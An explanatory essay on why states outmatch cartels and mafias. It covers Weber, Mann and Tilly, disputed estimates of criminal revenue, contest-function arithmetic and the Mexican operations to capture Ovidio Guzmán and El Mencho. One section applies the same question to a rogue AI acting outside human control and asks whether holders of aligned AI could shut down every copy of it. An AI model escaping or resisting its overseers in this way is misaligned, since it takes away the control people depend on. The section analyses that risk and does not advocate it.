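# Why states stay stronger than cartels and mafias, and whether the same margin would hold against rogue AI

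## What it means for a state to be stronger than a criminal organization

Organized crime is crime run as a lasting business. Drug cartels, mafias, large street gangs and similar groups operate inside the borders of governments that nearly always have more money, more staff and better information than they do. Governments also have the power to make law, which no criminal group has. Together, these advantages are the capability gap. The gap is wide in most countries, but criminal groups can survive for a long time despite it. The Sicilian mafia dates back at least to Italian unification in 1861, according to *Organised Crime, State, and the Legitimate Monopoly of Violence* (Murphy and Vanin, 2022), and it has since outlived a monarchy and a dictatorship. The gap also bears on whether governments and companies with trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) systems could keep a comparable lead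 over AI systems that have slipped out of human control.

### What a state is, and how far it reaches

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture, he described it as the community that, within a territory, "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". He defined the state by its means because he thought states' purposes vary too much to define it. In Weber's view, states have other means and normally use those, but force is the one specific to them. Others also use violence, but they have the right to do so only as far as the state permits. A licensed security guard therefore fits the definition, and a hired killer breaks the state's rule without refuting it. A group whose own claim to use force rightfully won general acceptance would be a more serious challenge to the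 state's monopoly.

A government can hold this monopoly and still have little grip on its subjects' lives. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes despotic power, the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups in society, from infrastructural power, the capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions throughout the territory. Mann's example of despotic power is the Red Queen, who can order the beheading of anyone at hand but whose subjects are fairly safe once out of her sight. Modern democratic governments are nearly the opposite. Their leaders may not kill opponents or seize their property, but the state can tax wages at source, which no state before about 1850 could do without the consent of the taxpayer or his neighbours. It can also call up records on almost everyone and enforce its will within the day almost anywhere.

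Mann combined the two dimensions into four ideal types. Feudal states were weak on both. Imperial states such as Rome had vast despotic power but shallow reach, while capitalist democracies, which he called bureaucratic, are the reverse. Authoritarian states are strong on both. His approximate cases were Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, although he suspected that their despotic power had reduced their reach somewhat, because neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

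Infrastructural power is close to what political scientists now call state capacity, a government's ability to tax, gather information and carry out its decisions across its territory. This kind of power matters most against organized crime, because even a ruler who can execute anyone he likes has to find the smugglers first.

Mann argued that states do not owe their reach to better tools, because no tool of power belongs to the state by nature. Writing is his main example. Scribes in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states developed it to record who owned and owed what, and for a long time it served despots. By about the start of the first millennium BC, when alphabetic script was becoming common, traders and village priests had taken it up, and peoples such as the Phoenicians and Greeks used it to rival the empires. States have also taken up techniques that began outside them.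 A mafia can keep accounts, buy rifles and hire lawyers, as a ministry does. Mann thought the state was unique in its form of organization, a single centre with authority over everyone inside a bounded territory. A corporation controls a function wherever it finds customers, and a church deals mostly with matters of faith. Either would have to become something like a state to do the state's job.

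### Cartels, mafias and gangs

The legal definition of a criminal group is very broad. The convention against transnational organized crime (United Nations, 2000) defines one as three or more people who act together over a period of time to commit at least one serious crime for material gain, where "serious" means a maximum sentence of four years or more. The group doesn't need fixed roles, stable membership or a developed structure, so three people who steal cars together for a season could qualify. Only a smaller set of groups is worth comparing with a state, so from here on "criminal organization" means a lasting organization that earns money from illegal business and backs it with violence or bribery.

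Within that set, the most useful way to distinguish groups is by how they make their money. Varese (2025), in *Production, Trade and Governance*, divided organized crime into making illegal goods and services, moving them, and governing the people who make and move them, and he matched these activities to those of firms, traders and governments in the legal world. A cartel, in the sense common in writing on Latin America, is essentially a trafficking business that profits from the difference between the price of a kilo of cocaine in Colombia (about $1,500, in the 2019 figures Varese cites) and in the United States (about $69,000). A mafia sells protection, as the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued about Sicily. It charges people to guard their property, settle their disputes and keep their competitors away. A street gang is a local group, usually of young people, whose business and authority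 seldom extend beyond a few neighbourhoods.

Groups can move between these categories. Varese thinks that some Mexican cartels, and Pablo Escobar's organization in Medellín, began in trade and later moved into governance. He also draws on fieldwork in Félix-Pyat, a neighbourhood of Marseille, where a young gang known as "les petits" first tried to control drug sales. In 2019 the gang tortured a runaway who had tried to sell there independently. By 2023 its members had written to residents, apologizing for past misunderstandings, promising to look after the area and threatening anyone who went to the police. Soon afterwards residents saw them cleaning the streets.

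Most economists use Gambetta's account of the mafia. Scalia (2016), in *Crime, Networks and Power*, objected that an "industry of private protection" leaves out the mafia's political, social and cultural sides. The objection is partly fair, since a group that gets its own people elected does more than sell a service. But protection is still the right place to start a comparison with states, because states provide it too. The mafia's history also fits Gambetta's account. Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812, which put feudal lords' guards and soldiers out of work, and after unification the new Italian state enforced its laws there very weakly. Landlords feared peasant revolts. In Murphy and Vanin's summary, mafia lords recruited the idle armed men and went into the protection business.

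A government can seldom exclude a citizen from the safety it provides, whereas a mafia protects those who pay and may rob those who do not. Murphy and Vanin point out that mafia protection creates its own demand. The threat that the customer pays to avoid may come from the seller. Even where it does not, thieves turned away from a guarded farm move on to an unguarded one, whose owner then has a stronger reason to pay. This makes it very hard for any one farmer to stop paying.

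### States as successful rackets

A mafia sells protection under threat, and it is not obvious that young states did anything else. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist and historian Charles Tilly called war making and state making "quintessential protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy". He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it, whereas a legitimate protector sells a needed shield against a danger he has little control over. Many governments ran rackets by this test. Tilly observed that they have often stirred up or invented the foreign threats against which they offer safety, and that their own soldiers and tax collectors have often been the largest threat to their subjects' livelihoods.

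Tilly drew on the economics of Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. If a prince spends 50 units of money holding off foreign enemies and keeping his subjects in line, and collects 75 in taxes, the remaining 25 are tribute, the protector's monopoly profit. If a merchant pays 10 of those 75 while his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access to world markets, he is 5 better off than they are. Lane called this advantage protection rent. The prince and the merchant both gain at other people's expense. Tilly saw the same logic in a ship owner who pays off a union boss to escape the strikes that hit his rivals. Lane also held that producing violence gets cheaper with scale and that competition in it raises costs, which favours a single supplier.

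European rulers took centuries to monopolize force. Kings commissioned pirates as privateers and hired former bandits, and many soldiers went back to robbery when a war ended. Kings could not fight without the private armies of their lords, who were also their likeliest rivals. In England the Tudors broke up the lords' armed retinues, tore down their fortresses, pushed them to settle disputes without violence and discouraged tenants and dependents from cooperating with them. Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in France in the 1620s, and Tilly estimates that the royal monopoly of force took another half-century to establish. Even then the king had too few officials to reach ordinary subjects, so local magnates governed on his behalf. Governments later replaced the magnates by extending their own administration to local areas and building police forces that answered to the state instead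 of to a local patron.

In Tilly's account, war and state-building reinforced each other. Rulers needed money to fight wars. To raise it, they had to set up collectors, accounts and courts, and defeat local strongmen who would otherwise have kept the revenue. This apparatus then made it easier to fight the next war and collect the next tax. People resisted, and rulers secured their compliance by guaranteeing rights and granting representative assemblies and courts of appeal.

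The evidence for this is thin. Tilly himself wrote that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". It generalizes from Western Europe, above all from France after 1600, and he warned against using Europe's past to predict the future of poorer countries. Still, writers who study crime have reached a similar conclusion. Varese puts states and mafias in one category, with legality as the key difference between them. If that is right, the present gap between a government and a mafia is a result of history and needs explaining. Superior tools don't explain it, for Mann's reasons, and neither does the claim that states protect people while gangs extort them.

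Legitimacy may explain part of a state's advantage over a criminal organization. Tilly, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, defined legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a given authority's decisions. When a tax office freezes an account, the bank complies, a court upholds the order and a foreign government may help. A mafia boss's order binds only those who fear him or profit from him. Tilly added that other authorities are more likely to support one that already commands substantial force, so the same organizations tend to accumulate both force and recognition.

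### Three readings of "stronger"

The claim that a government is stronger than a cartel may mean that the government has more total strength, which is everything a side owns or could mobilize, including its budget, soldiers, files and allies. It may instead mean that the government has more applied strength, the part of that total a side brings to one place at one time. A state with a hundred thousand police officers might have two of them on a street where a gang has twenty members. Or the claim may be a prediction that the state can eliminate the cartel, which means breaking it up and preventing it or a successor from coming back.

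A state may be able to defeat a criminal organization by force without being able to control daily life in the organization's territory, and this happens more often than the word "stronger" suggests. Mann made a similar point about armies, which can strike across a much larger area than the one in which they can control everyday behaviour. He gave the example of Britain's expedition to the Falklands, which defeated the Argentine regime and could have punished it again, but could not provide the islands with a political future. Similarly, a police raid on a gang's territory shows that the state can get in, but not who will settle quarrels there the following week.

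Latin America is the clearest case of states that are far stronger than criminal groups overall but rarely eliminate them. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) used a 2020 survey of 18 countries, with 1,000 to 1,200 respondents in each, that asked whether criminal groups operated where people lived and what those groups did there. Fourteen per cent said that such groups kept order or reduced crime, which corresponds to some 77 to 101 million people. Respondents could have taken "where you live" to mean the neighbourhood or the whole municipality, but the paper gives reasons to think that the survey undercounts more than it overcounts, and reweighting for unrepresentative samples still gave 67 to 90 million. These groups rarely pose a serious military challenge and do not try to overthrow the state, whose forces can usually enter the areas at will, though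 sometimes with violence. Weak state presence is a poor explanation for the groups' survival, because the places they governed had on average more police stations, schools, hospitals and other signs of state presence than the places where they operated without governing. The data cannot show which causes which.

The survey also doesn't settle whether these governments cannot eliminate the groups or choose not to. Murphy and Vanin write that a government may tolerate a criminal organization or come to terms with it, may be unable to curb it, or may find the cost too high. Calling a state "able to eliminate" a group therefore always leaves unstated what it would have to give up in money, lives or civil liberties. If no government would accept the losses needed to destroy a gang, the state's greater strength is of limited use to the people who live under that gang.

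### The same question about AI

An aligned AI does what the accountable people directing it intend. A rogue AI acts against the intentions of its developers and operators and outside their control. Both need compute, the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to train and run AI systems. Compute plays roughly the part that budget and staff play for a police force. If governments and companies with aligned AI held most of the compute, would they stay ahead of a rogue AI that was just as intelligent? The comparison with crime is attractive because police officers and traffickers are all human, so they come close to being equally intelligent. A hopeful answer relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI can use any plan that unaligned AI can use to gain influence. "Ahead" is as ambiguous here as "stronger"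 is for states. It could mean having more compute in total or more at work where the rogue system is acting, and neither guarantees the power to shut down every copy of it.

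## How large the gap is in money and manpower

Governments publish their budgets and payrolls but criminal organizations don't, so any comparison relies on an estimate of the criminal side, often a bad one. Published estimates of the Italian mafias' yearly income range from about €10 billion to €150 billion. Italy's total public spending is far higher than even the largest estimate, but its spending on the police and prosecutors who work on organized crime can be lower than even the smallest.

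### What the groups earn

The United Nations puts the drug income of Mexican criminal groups at $12.1 billion a year, according to Vallarta Daily's *Mexico’s drug cartels generate over $12 billion annually* (2025), a press report on the UN's latest World Drug Report. Heroin brought in $4.8 billion of that, cocaine $4.5 billion and methamphetamine $2.8 billion. The data cover 2015 to 2018 and omit fentanyl, which Mexican groups now ship north in large quantities, so the total is a dated guide to the present trade. The groups' drug income was about 1 per cent of Mexico's gross domestic product (GDP), which was around $1.2 trillion at the time.

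The same $12.1 billion is less than a tenth of one per cent of GDP in the United States, the main market. American users spent $146 billion on drugs in 2016, but most of the money stays with importers, wholesalers and street sellers inside the country. Few of those sellers appear to belong to a cartel. *Reducing Drug Trafficking Revenues and Violence in Mexico* (Kilmer, Caulkins and colleagues, 2010), a paper for the US research institute RAND, cites a survey of prisoners in the United States. Of the Mexican nationals serving time for selling drugs, 94 per cent reported no tie to any organization.

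A consultant at the firm Integralia gave a much larger figure for Mexico in Líder Empresarial's *Organized Crime*, saying the criminal economy could be worth 3.5 per cent of GDP. That is about 1.27 trillion pesos, or some $70 billion at 18 pesos to the dollar. Part of the difference is that he was describing all organized crime, while the UN counted three drugs. The magazine did not explain how he reached the number, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difference is error.

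The most carefully documented estimate for Italy is in Calderoni's *Mythical numbers and the proceeds of organized crime* (2014), which put mafia revenue from nine illegal activities at about €10.7 billion a year, within a range of €8.4 billion to €13 billion. *Le mafie sono la 4ª industria del Paese* (2024), by the artisans' and small-business association CGIA, used a figure of €40 billion and ranked the mafias fourth by turnover, behind the energy companies Eni and Enel and the state-run electricity body GSE. CGIA counted Nigerian and East European groups as well as Italian ones. It credited the figure to a Bank of Italy paper, Mocetti and Rizzica's *Organized crime in Italy* (2021), which described the extent of mafia presence as extremely hard to observe and so to measure with confidence.

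Two still larger figures, €138 billion and €150 billion, have had most of the press attention.

| Whose income | Amount per year | Share of GDP | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican groups, from three drugs | $12.1 billion | about 1% of Mexico's, under 0.1% of the US's | 2015–2018 | UN data in Vallarta Daily |
| Organized crime in Mexico, all activities | about 1.27 trillion pesos | 3.5% | 2025 | Líder Empresarial |
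| Mafias in Italy, nine activities | €8.4–13 billion | 0.6–0.9% | 2004–2012 | Calderoni |
| Mafias in Italy, including foreign groups | €40 billion | 2% | 2021 paper | CGIA |
| "Mafia Inc." | €138 billion | about 9% | 2010 | SOS Impresa, cited by Calderoni |
| Italian mafias, as widely reported | €150 billion | about 10% | 2011 | Press and EU figure, traced by Calderoni |

### Working back from what users buy

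Kilmer and colleagues published the RAND paper shortly before Californians voted on legalizing marijuana, to estimate how much Mexican traffickers stood to lose. They began with American consumers because the flaws in surveys of drug users are known.

One estimate of Mexican groups' cocaine revenue assumes that Americans spend $30 billion a year on the drug. At $145 per pure gram, that buys 207 tonnes of pure cocaine. Cocaine at the south-western border is about 82 per cent pure, so some 252 tonnes must cross it. At the wholesale price there of $17,000 a kilo, that amount is worth $4.3 billion. If Mexican groups carry 80 per cent of it, they take in $3.4 billion. Taking 80 per cent of retail spending instead would give $24 billion, seven times as much.

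The marijuana estimate is total US consumption (3,300 tonnes) multiplied by Mexico's share of it (40 to 67 per cent) and by the border price ($880 a kilo). Because each input was uncertain, the calculation was run 10,000 times with values drawn at random from a plausible range. Eighty per cent of the results fell between $1.1 billion and $2 billion, and the best guess was about $1.5 billion.

The method depends on an accurate consumption figure, and a small group of heavy users accounts for most consumption. In one breakdown the RAND team used, 4 per cent of the past year's marijuana users smoked two-thirds of the total. If the true share were 2 or 6 per cent, which no survey could rule out, total consumption would be a third lower or higher. Heavy users are also the hardest people to reach with a household survey. The data for cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine were weaker still, and the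 team called those figures exploratory. Its total for the three was $5.1 billion, against the UN's $12.1 billion for the same drugs a few years later. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from growth in the trade and how much from a change of method.

### Working forward from fields, seizures and ledgers

The alternative is to estimate how much a country produces, subtract what the authorities seize and what people use at home, and price the rest. The American government's estimates of Mexican marijuana production show how unreliable this can be. They rose from 5,700 tonnes in 1988 to 47,000 tonnes in 1989 because of "changes in estimation techniques" that the published report did not explain. The official figure for 2008 was 21,500 tonnes. Kilmer and colleagues calculated that, for this to be right, every American who had used marijuana in the past month would have had to smoke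 about one joint every two waking hours, all year.

Some analysts estimate the size of the drug trade from seizures alone. If the police seize 10 tonnes and are thought to catch a tenth of shipments, the estimate is 100 tonnes. But nobody knows the true proportion, and it changes with the drug, the border crossing and police effort. The area of cannabis destroyed in Mexico fell by about half between 2006 and 2008 as the army turned from destroying crops to fighting violence, so the harvest may not have shrunk.

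The value of seized assets also can't be compared directly with criminals' yearly revenue. Between 2010 and 2024 the Italian authorities seized assets worth about €90 billion that they linked to organized crime, according to *Il contrasto alla criminalità organizzata* (2025), a study by SVIMEZ, a research institute on the economy of southern Italy. That is about €6 billion a year, more than half of the yearly revenue that Calderoni estimated. But a seized hotel may represent twenty years of income, and a seizure is a provisional step that SVIMEZ counts separately from confiscation. Financial alerts are even easier to misread. In 2024 Italy's antimafia investigators identified €49.2 billion in suspicious transactions with a possible link to organized crime, but that total counts the same euro again every time it moves between accounts. Italy also has no single database of seizures or of proven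 money laundering.

The best evidence comes from inside the criminal groups themselves. Former senior mafiosi who sought the Italian state's protection, known as *pentiti*, described how their organizations worked. Wiretaps revealed similar details about the American Mafia, and a computer captured from a senior member of the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla army, revealed much about its drug business. Records like these can show actual income and expenses, which no survey can. But they cover only one group, for the months or years in which someone kept accounts, and an analyst who uses them to estimate totals for a whole country is guessing. For Mexico, Kilmer and colleagues knew of no comparable records in 2010.

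### Mythical numbers

Peter Reuter, a co-author of the RAND paper, had been criticizing crime statistics since the early 1980s. He called estimates "mythical numbers" if they had no basis in evidence and gained authority through repetition. Such numbers are nearly always too high. In 1969 a leading criminologist uncritically repeated one mafia leader's claim that his organization was bigger than General Motors, which Reuter later showed was false.

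A more recent case is the claim that Mexican traffickers earned 60 per cent of their drug income from marijuana. It came from a 2006 White House document that put their drug revenue at $13.9 billion, including $8.57 billion from marijuana, without showing any calculations. Kilmer and colleagues at RAND divided the marijuana figure by the border price and got 9,700 tonnes, nearly three times their estimate of total American consumption. If that much had come from Mexico, then with marijuana from other sources added, the typical current user would have been smoking about four and a half joints a day. The RAND team estimated marijuana's share of the traffickers' drug income at 15 to 26 per cent. Their estimate for the other three drugs combined almost exactly matched the White House's, so the unsupported marijuana figure alone had roughly doubled the traffickers' apparent income. The White House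 drug office publicly distanced itself from the 60 per cent claim in September 2010, but campaigners for legalization had already used it.

Calderoni traced the more complicated history of Italy's €150 billion figure. Economists had tried to measure the hidden economy through the demand for cash, reasoning that people who hide their income avoid bank payments. One such study put the criminal part of the economy at 10.9 per cent of GDP for 2005 to 2008. It relied on the number of reported drug and prostitution offences, which rises when the police look harder. A later version by the same economists put it at 6.6 to 8 per cent. The Bank of Italy's deputy governor mentioned these studies to the Italian parliament in June 2012 but said they did not allow accurate calculation. Parliament's Antimafia Commission misreported the figure for all crime as the turnover of the mafias, and the European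 Commission wrongly credited it to the Bank of Italy.

SOS Impresa, an association of business owners who campaign against extortion, produced the €138 billion estimate without explaining its method. It put the mafias' drug revenue alone at €65 billion, when most estimates for the entire Italian drug trade were between €6 billion and €9 billion. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime thought the association's estimates were "most probably gross overestimates".

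Calderoni estimated mafia revenue in three steps. He first estimated the revenue of each of the nine illegal activities in each region, whoever earned it, which added up to about €22.8 billion. He then assigned part of this to the mafias. For cocaine, he assumed that they could control 40 to 80 per cent of the market in regions where they were strong. Where they were weaker, he scaled this range down with an index built from mafia murders, arrests, dissolved town councils, confiscated assets and known groups. He used the full range for Sicily and 24 to 48 per cent for Lombardy, the region around Milan. Finally, he divided the result among the different mafias. The Camorra of Naples had the largest share, at €3.1 billion to €4.7 billion.

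The shares are the weak point, and Calderoni conceded that they may look like "informed guesswork". Extortion matters most, because it makes up 49 per cent of his total and he assigned all of it, everywhere in Italy, to the mafias. Transcrime, the research centre where he worked, had earlier put the revenue of Italy's whole drug trade at €7.7 billion and that of loan sharking at €2.2 billion. His update put them at €3.3 billion and €4.6 billion. The changes largely offset each other, so the mafias' overall range hardly moved. He left out rigged public contracts and several other sources of income for lack of data, so the true figure could well be higher. Even if it were twice as high, it would be about a seventh of €150 billion.

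Reuter gave three reasons why bad numbers survive. No organized interest wants accurate ones, while many people gain from high ones; scholars have little to gain from correcting them; and the numbers have almost no effect on policy, so the mistakes harm nobody. Calderoni accepted the first two reasons but doubted the third, because the European Commission had used the €150 billion estimate to argue for new law, and some parties in Italy's 2013 election campaign proposed to repair the public finances with confiscated mafia money. A government that budgeted for €150 billion and found €10 billion would be €140 billion short.

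### Revenue, profit and money for a fight

The figures so far are revenue, before costs. According to the RAND paper, a kilo of cocaine cost about $2,000 in Colombia and $10,000 in Mexico, and sold for about $17,000 just across the US border. A Mexican group therefore made about $7,000 on a kilo bought in Mexico and $15,000 on one bought in Colombia, before paying for wages, bribes and lost shipments. On the roughly 200 tonnes that Mexican groups carried, that comes to $1.4 billion if they bought it all in Mexico and $3 billion if they bought it all in Colombia, from the same $3.4 billion in sales.

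Economists would also subtract the part of smugglers' earnings that compensates them for the risk of prison, injury and death. Nobody has good data on what remains, which is profit in the economic sense. Accounts of mafia profit are correspondingly loose. Blitz Quotidiano's *Mafia, una S.p.A. che fattura oltre 135 miliardi di euro* reported SOS Impresa's estimate that the mafias made nearly €70 billion on €135 billion of turnover, after investments and reserves. The association's next report put profit at €105 billion on €138 billion of turnover. Turnover had hardly changed, so the association had probably changed its definition of profit.

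Profit also differs from the money a group has for fighting the state. Much of it leaves the business, and SVIMEZ describes mafias putting money into property, small manufacturers and farms. Profit also leaves out what the group has already spent on gunmen, lookouts and bribed officials, because those are costs. For this reason Kilmer and colleagues, who were interested in violence, preferred revenue. They thought it plausible that total revenue, rather than profit alone, fuels the killing and the corruption. Revenue is a sensible measure for tracking one group over time, since a group that loses a fifth of its sales has less to spend on everything. For comparing a group with a government, it gives only an upper limit, because a cartel also has to spend some of its revenue on buying more cocaine.

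### Counting people

Cartel membership is harder to pin down than money. The head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration said in 2023 that the Sinaloa Cartel and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel had more than 40,000 operatives in over 100 countries, according to Mexico News Daily's *Study identifies crime groups among Mexico's biggest employers*. Researchers, including one at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, used a model to estimate that all of Mexico's cartels together had 160,000 to 185,000 members in 2022.

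Any such number depends on who counts as a member. An analyst at InSight Crime, which studies crime in the Americas, asked whether the model should include a politician who takes money or someone who helps a group only once.

A police officer on a cartel's payroll is an even harder case, because he counts in both totals. Businesses can also belong to both sides. CGIA estimated that about 150,000 Italian firms, roughly 3 per cent of the total, might have some connection to organized crime, but stressed that only an investigation could establish a connection in any one case. Italy's chief antimafia prosecutor, quoted by SVIMEZ, told parliament in 2023 that such firms are more often the mafia's partners than its victims.

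### One ratio, worked several ways

By Calderoni's central estimate, the mafias earn 0.7 per cent of Italian GDP. Italian public spending is roughly half of GDP, so the state spends about 70 euros for every euro the mafias earn. But most of that money goes on pensions, hospitals, schools and debt interest, and no government can move it to the police at short notice.

If police, courts and prisons together cost 2 per cent of GDP, an ordinary level for a European country, the state's advantage falls to just under three to one. But most police officers and judges deal with burglary, traffic, divorce and other matters. If a tenth of the money goes on organized crime, the mafias take in three and a half euros for every euro spent on pursuing them. Spending would match the mafias' revenue if organized crime took up 35 per cent of the police and justice budget.

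The gap also depends on the estimate of mafia revenue. The table below shows state spending per euro of mafia revenue under each estimate, with the same round assumptions about public spending.

| What counts as state spending | Revenue at 0.7% of GDP | Revenue at 2% | Revenue at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public spending (50% of GDP) | 71 | 25 | 5 |
| Police, courts and prisons (2%) | 2.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
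| A tenth of police, courts and prisons (0.2%) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The results run from 71 to 0.02, and they depend far more on the measure of state spending than on the revenue estimate. The bottom row is unfair to the state because it compares only the money the state uses against the mafias with all the money the mafias earn. A fair comparison has to narrow both sides or neither. Nobody knows how much of their revenue the mafias spend on violence, bribery and avoiding arrest, but if it were a tenth, the state would again have an advantage of about three to one.

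National figures also don't show how much mafia revenue varies by region. Calderoni's estimate is nearly 3 per cent of regional GDP in Calabria and Campania, about four times the national share, and well below 1 per cent in most of the north.

Ratios of this kind leave out what a criminal organization has besides money. The American Mafia lost bootlegging, its main business, when the United States repealed Prohibition in 1933. It should have collapsed if income had been the source of its strength, but it kept its reputation for carrying out threats and its hold on corrupt police departments, as Kilmer and colleagues pointed out. It continued with gambling and labour racketeering for another half-century. By 2000 it was close to extinction outside New York, after a federal law enforcement campaign and changes in migration and city politics.

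## Total strength against strength at one place and time

Who wins a particular fight depends on applied strength, the people and weapons that get there in time. We could not predict the winner from each side's money alone, even with a perfect count. Economists have a simple formula for this kind of contest, and we can roughly check it against recent fighting in Mexico and Haiti.

### A formula for a single fight

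A contest success function turns the effort of two rivals into each side's chance of winning. The most common version is

p = G^m / (G^m + C^m)

where p is the government's chance, G and C are the efforts of the government and the criminal group, and m measures how decisively effort counts. If m is close to zero, the result is nearly a coin toss whatever either side does. At m = 1 each side's chance equals its share of the total effort, and at higher values even a modest advantage makes victory very likely.

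The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in a 1980 essay on rent-seeking, where rivals spend money to win a favour such as a monopoly. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) treated such competition as one of many kinds of conflict, along with battles, lawsuits, election campaigns and sibling rivalry.

Suppose a state has 100 units of strength and 50 places to guard. If it spreads them evenly, it has 2 in each place. A criminal group has 4 units and gathers them all in one place. The state has 25 times the group's total strength, yet its chance of winning there is 2/(2 + 4), or one third, at m = 1. At m = 2 it is 4/(4 + 16), or one fifth. A higher m means more decisive fighting, which favours whichever side has more strength in that place, so the state's odds get worse as m rises.

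| State's units in the place, against the group's 4 | State's chance at m = 1 | State's chance at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (even spread) | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 86% |
| 100 (everything it has) | 96% | 99.8% |

The state could match the group by moving 2 more units, only 2 per cent of its strength, to the right place, but it has to know which place that is. Without that knowledge, it would need 4 units in each of the 50 places just to have even odds. That is 200 units, fifty times what the group has.

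The formula has a respectable theoretical basis. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya surveyed contest functions, grouped their derivations into four types and found that the ratio form follows from all four. Applied to combat, though, it has the odd feature that only the ratio of forces matters, so 2 against 4 gives the same odds as 200 against 400. Hirshleifer compared it with a version in which the odds depend on the difference between the two forces. Each extra soldier then raises a side's chance of winning by more than the last until the sides are level, and by less after that, which seems closer to how battles go. A side that sends nobody also keeps some chance of winning something, whereas under the ratio formula it loses everything to any opponent who turns up.

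Both versions make the group the favourite in the example. Neither gives reliable odds for a real gunfight, because m isn't known for any Mexican city and "effort" combines numbers, weapons, training and local knowledge. The formulas are more useful for comparing two fights between the same opponents, and two fights in Mexico allow this comparison.

### Culiacán in 2019 and 2023

On 17 October 2019, Mexican security forces went to a house in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, to arrest Ovidio Guzmán, a son of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the jailed former head of the Sinaloa Cartel. The United States had asked for his arrest a month earlier. According to the Mexican government's timeline, reported by Business Insider (2019), the operation began at 2 p.m., and the troops reached the house at 2.30, came under fire at 2.50 and had Guzmán outside at 3.15. They told him to phone his half-brother,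 Iván Archivaldo Guzmán, and ask him to call off the attack. The half-brother refused and threatened the soldiers and their families.

By then gunmen were ordering passengers off buses and using the buses to block roads around the city. They cut off the teams in the outer security ring, so backup could not reach the house. At a toll plaza outside the city, some 150 gunmen in 30 vehicles converged on soldiers guarding two convoys of fuel tankers. The cartel took 11 soldiers and officers hostage that day, most of them at the toll plaza. Other gunmen attacked a housing block where military families lived. The president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, learned of the operation only at 3.45, almost an hour after the shooting started. His security cabinet ordered Guzmán's release, and the cartel then freed its hostages. Eight people died by the government's count and 13 by the Associated Press's.

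*Mexican Cartel Strategic Note No. 35* (Weisz Argomedo, Sullivan and Bunker, 2023) cites reports of up to 700 gunmen. A common estimate for the government's side is 350. The state is again outnumbered two to one, as in the worked example, so the formula gives it the same chance of a third or a fifth. The match is partly luck, because both counts are rough and the fight was spread over a whole city. The attack on the toll plaza fits the reasoning better than the totals do. The cartel's men could go to places where a few soldiers had been left on routine duty and take something the government wanted back, without having to storm the house where the troops were strongest.

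The Mexican state had far more force than this, and about 8,000 soldiers and police were in the area within days, but they could not help the men at the house that afternoon. The security secretary, Alfonso Durazo, called the operation a "hasty action". *Inteligencia y contrainteligencia militar frente a fallos y desafíos* (Mendoza-Cortés, 2020) analyzes it as a failure of military intelligence and counterintelligence, a kind of failure that includes underestimating how fast an opponent can respond.

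Many commentators predicted that other groups would copy the cartel. Philip Johnson found little sign of this a year later, in his introduction to *The Battles After the Battle*, a collection of essays by Lettieri, Farfán-Méndez and Johnson. Violence in Mexico was still rising, but in familiar ways, and the security forces were still arresting criminal leaders. Cecilia Farfán-Méndez argued in the same collection that the day revealed how selectively the cartel normally uses violence. It had this strength all along but rarely showed it. Few groups could have done the same anyway, since it took hundreds of armed men within reach of one neighbourhood.

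The government tried again on 5 January 2023. Security forces caught Guzmán before dawn in Jesús María, 45 kilometres from the city, and this time they kept him. The defence secretary, General Luis Cresencio Sandoval, said the army had drawn on the experience of 2019, spending six months identifying the areas where Guzmán worked, reinforcing its bases, increasing training and putting reaction forces on standby on land and in the air. According to OnCubaNews, 3,586 members of the armed forces took part during and after the arrest, about ten times the estimate for 2019. If the cartel had again fielded 700 gunmen, the formula would give the state an 84 per cent chance at m = 1 and 96 per cent at m = 2.

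Accounts of the capture disagree. In Sandoval's version, a National Guard patrol came across six armoured pickup trucks, the men inside opened fire, and the Guard called in the army. A Mexican columnist quoted by Weisz Argomedo and colleagues wrote that 12 special forces soldiers evaded the cartel's lookouts for forty minutes, reached Guzmán's bedroom and held off about 60 guards. Alejandro Hope, a Mexican security analyst, suspected that the official story played down the investigation because investigators had not followed proper legal procedure. In both versions the fight started far from the city, when few people were on the streets.

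The cartel fought hard to free Ovidio Guzmán after his arrest. Mexico News Daily's *Fallout from Ovidio Guzmán's arrest in Sinaloa leaves 29 dead* describes 19 roadblocks, shots at a military and a commercial aircraft at Culiacán's airport, and about 12 hours of violence. The gunmen had .50-calibre machine guns and dozens of improvised armoured vehicles, and they killed a colonel. But an army plane flew Guzmán to Mexico City, and the gunmen were still blocking roads after he had left.

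Greater force made the arrest possible, but ten soldiers and 19 alleged criminals died, more than three times the official toll of 2019. The government said that no civilians were among the dead. Hope doubted that the arrest would change the cartel's structure, the drug trade or the level of violence, and pointed out that the capture of Guzmán's father had not destroyed the family's business.

### The killing of El Mencho

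The army's most important operation since then was also a planned raid on one man outside a big city. Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, founded the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG, from its Spanish name) around 2009 and led it for the next 17 years. On 22 February 2026, Mexican special forces went to detain him in Tapalpa, a town in the state of Jalisco, and his men opened fire. El Diario NY's *México asegura que mató al Mencho al repeler una agresión* reported the Defence Ministry's account that seven cartel members died, three soldiers were wounded, and troops arrested two people and seized equipment including armoured vehicles and rocket launchers that could bring down aircraft. Oseguera was one of three badly wounded men who died on the flight to Mexico City, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico Keeps Arresting Cartel Commanders* (2026).

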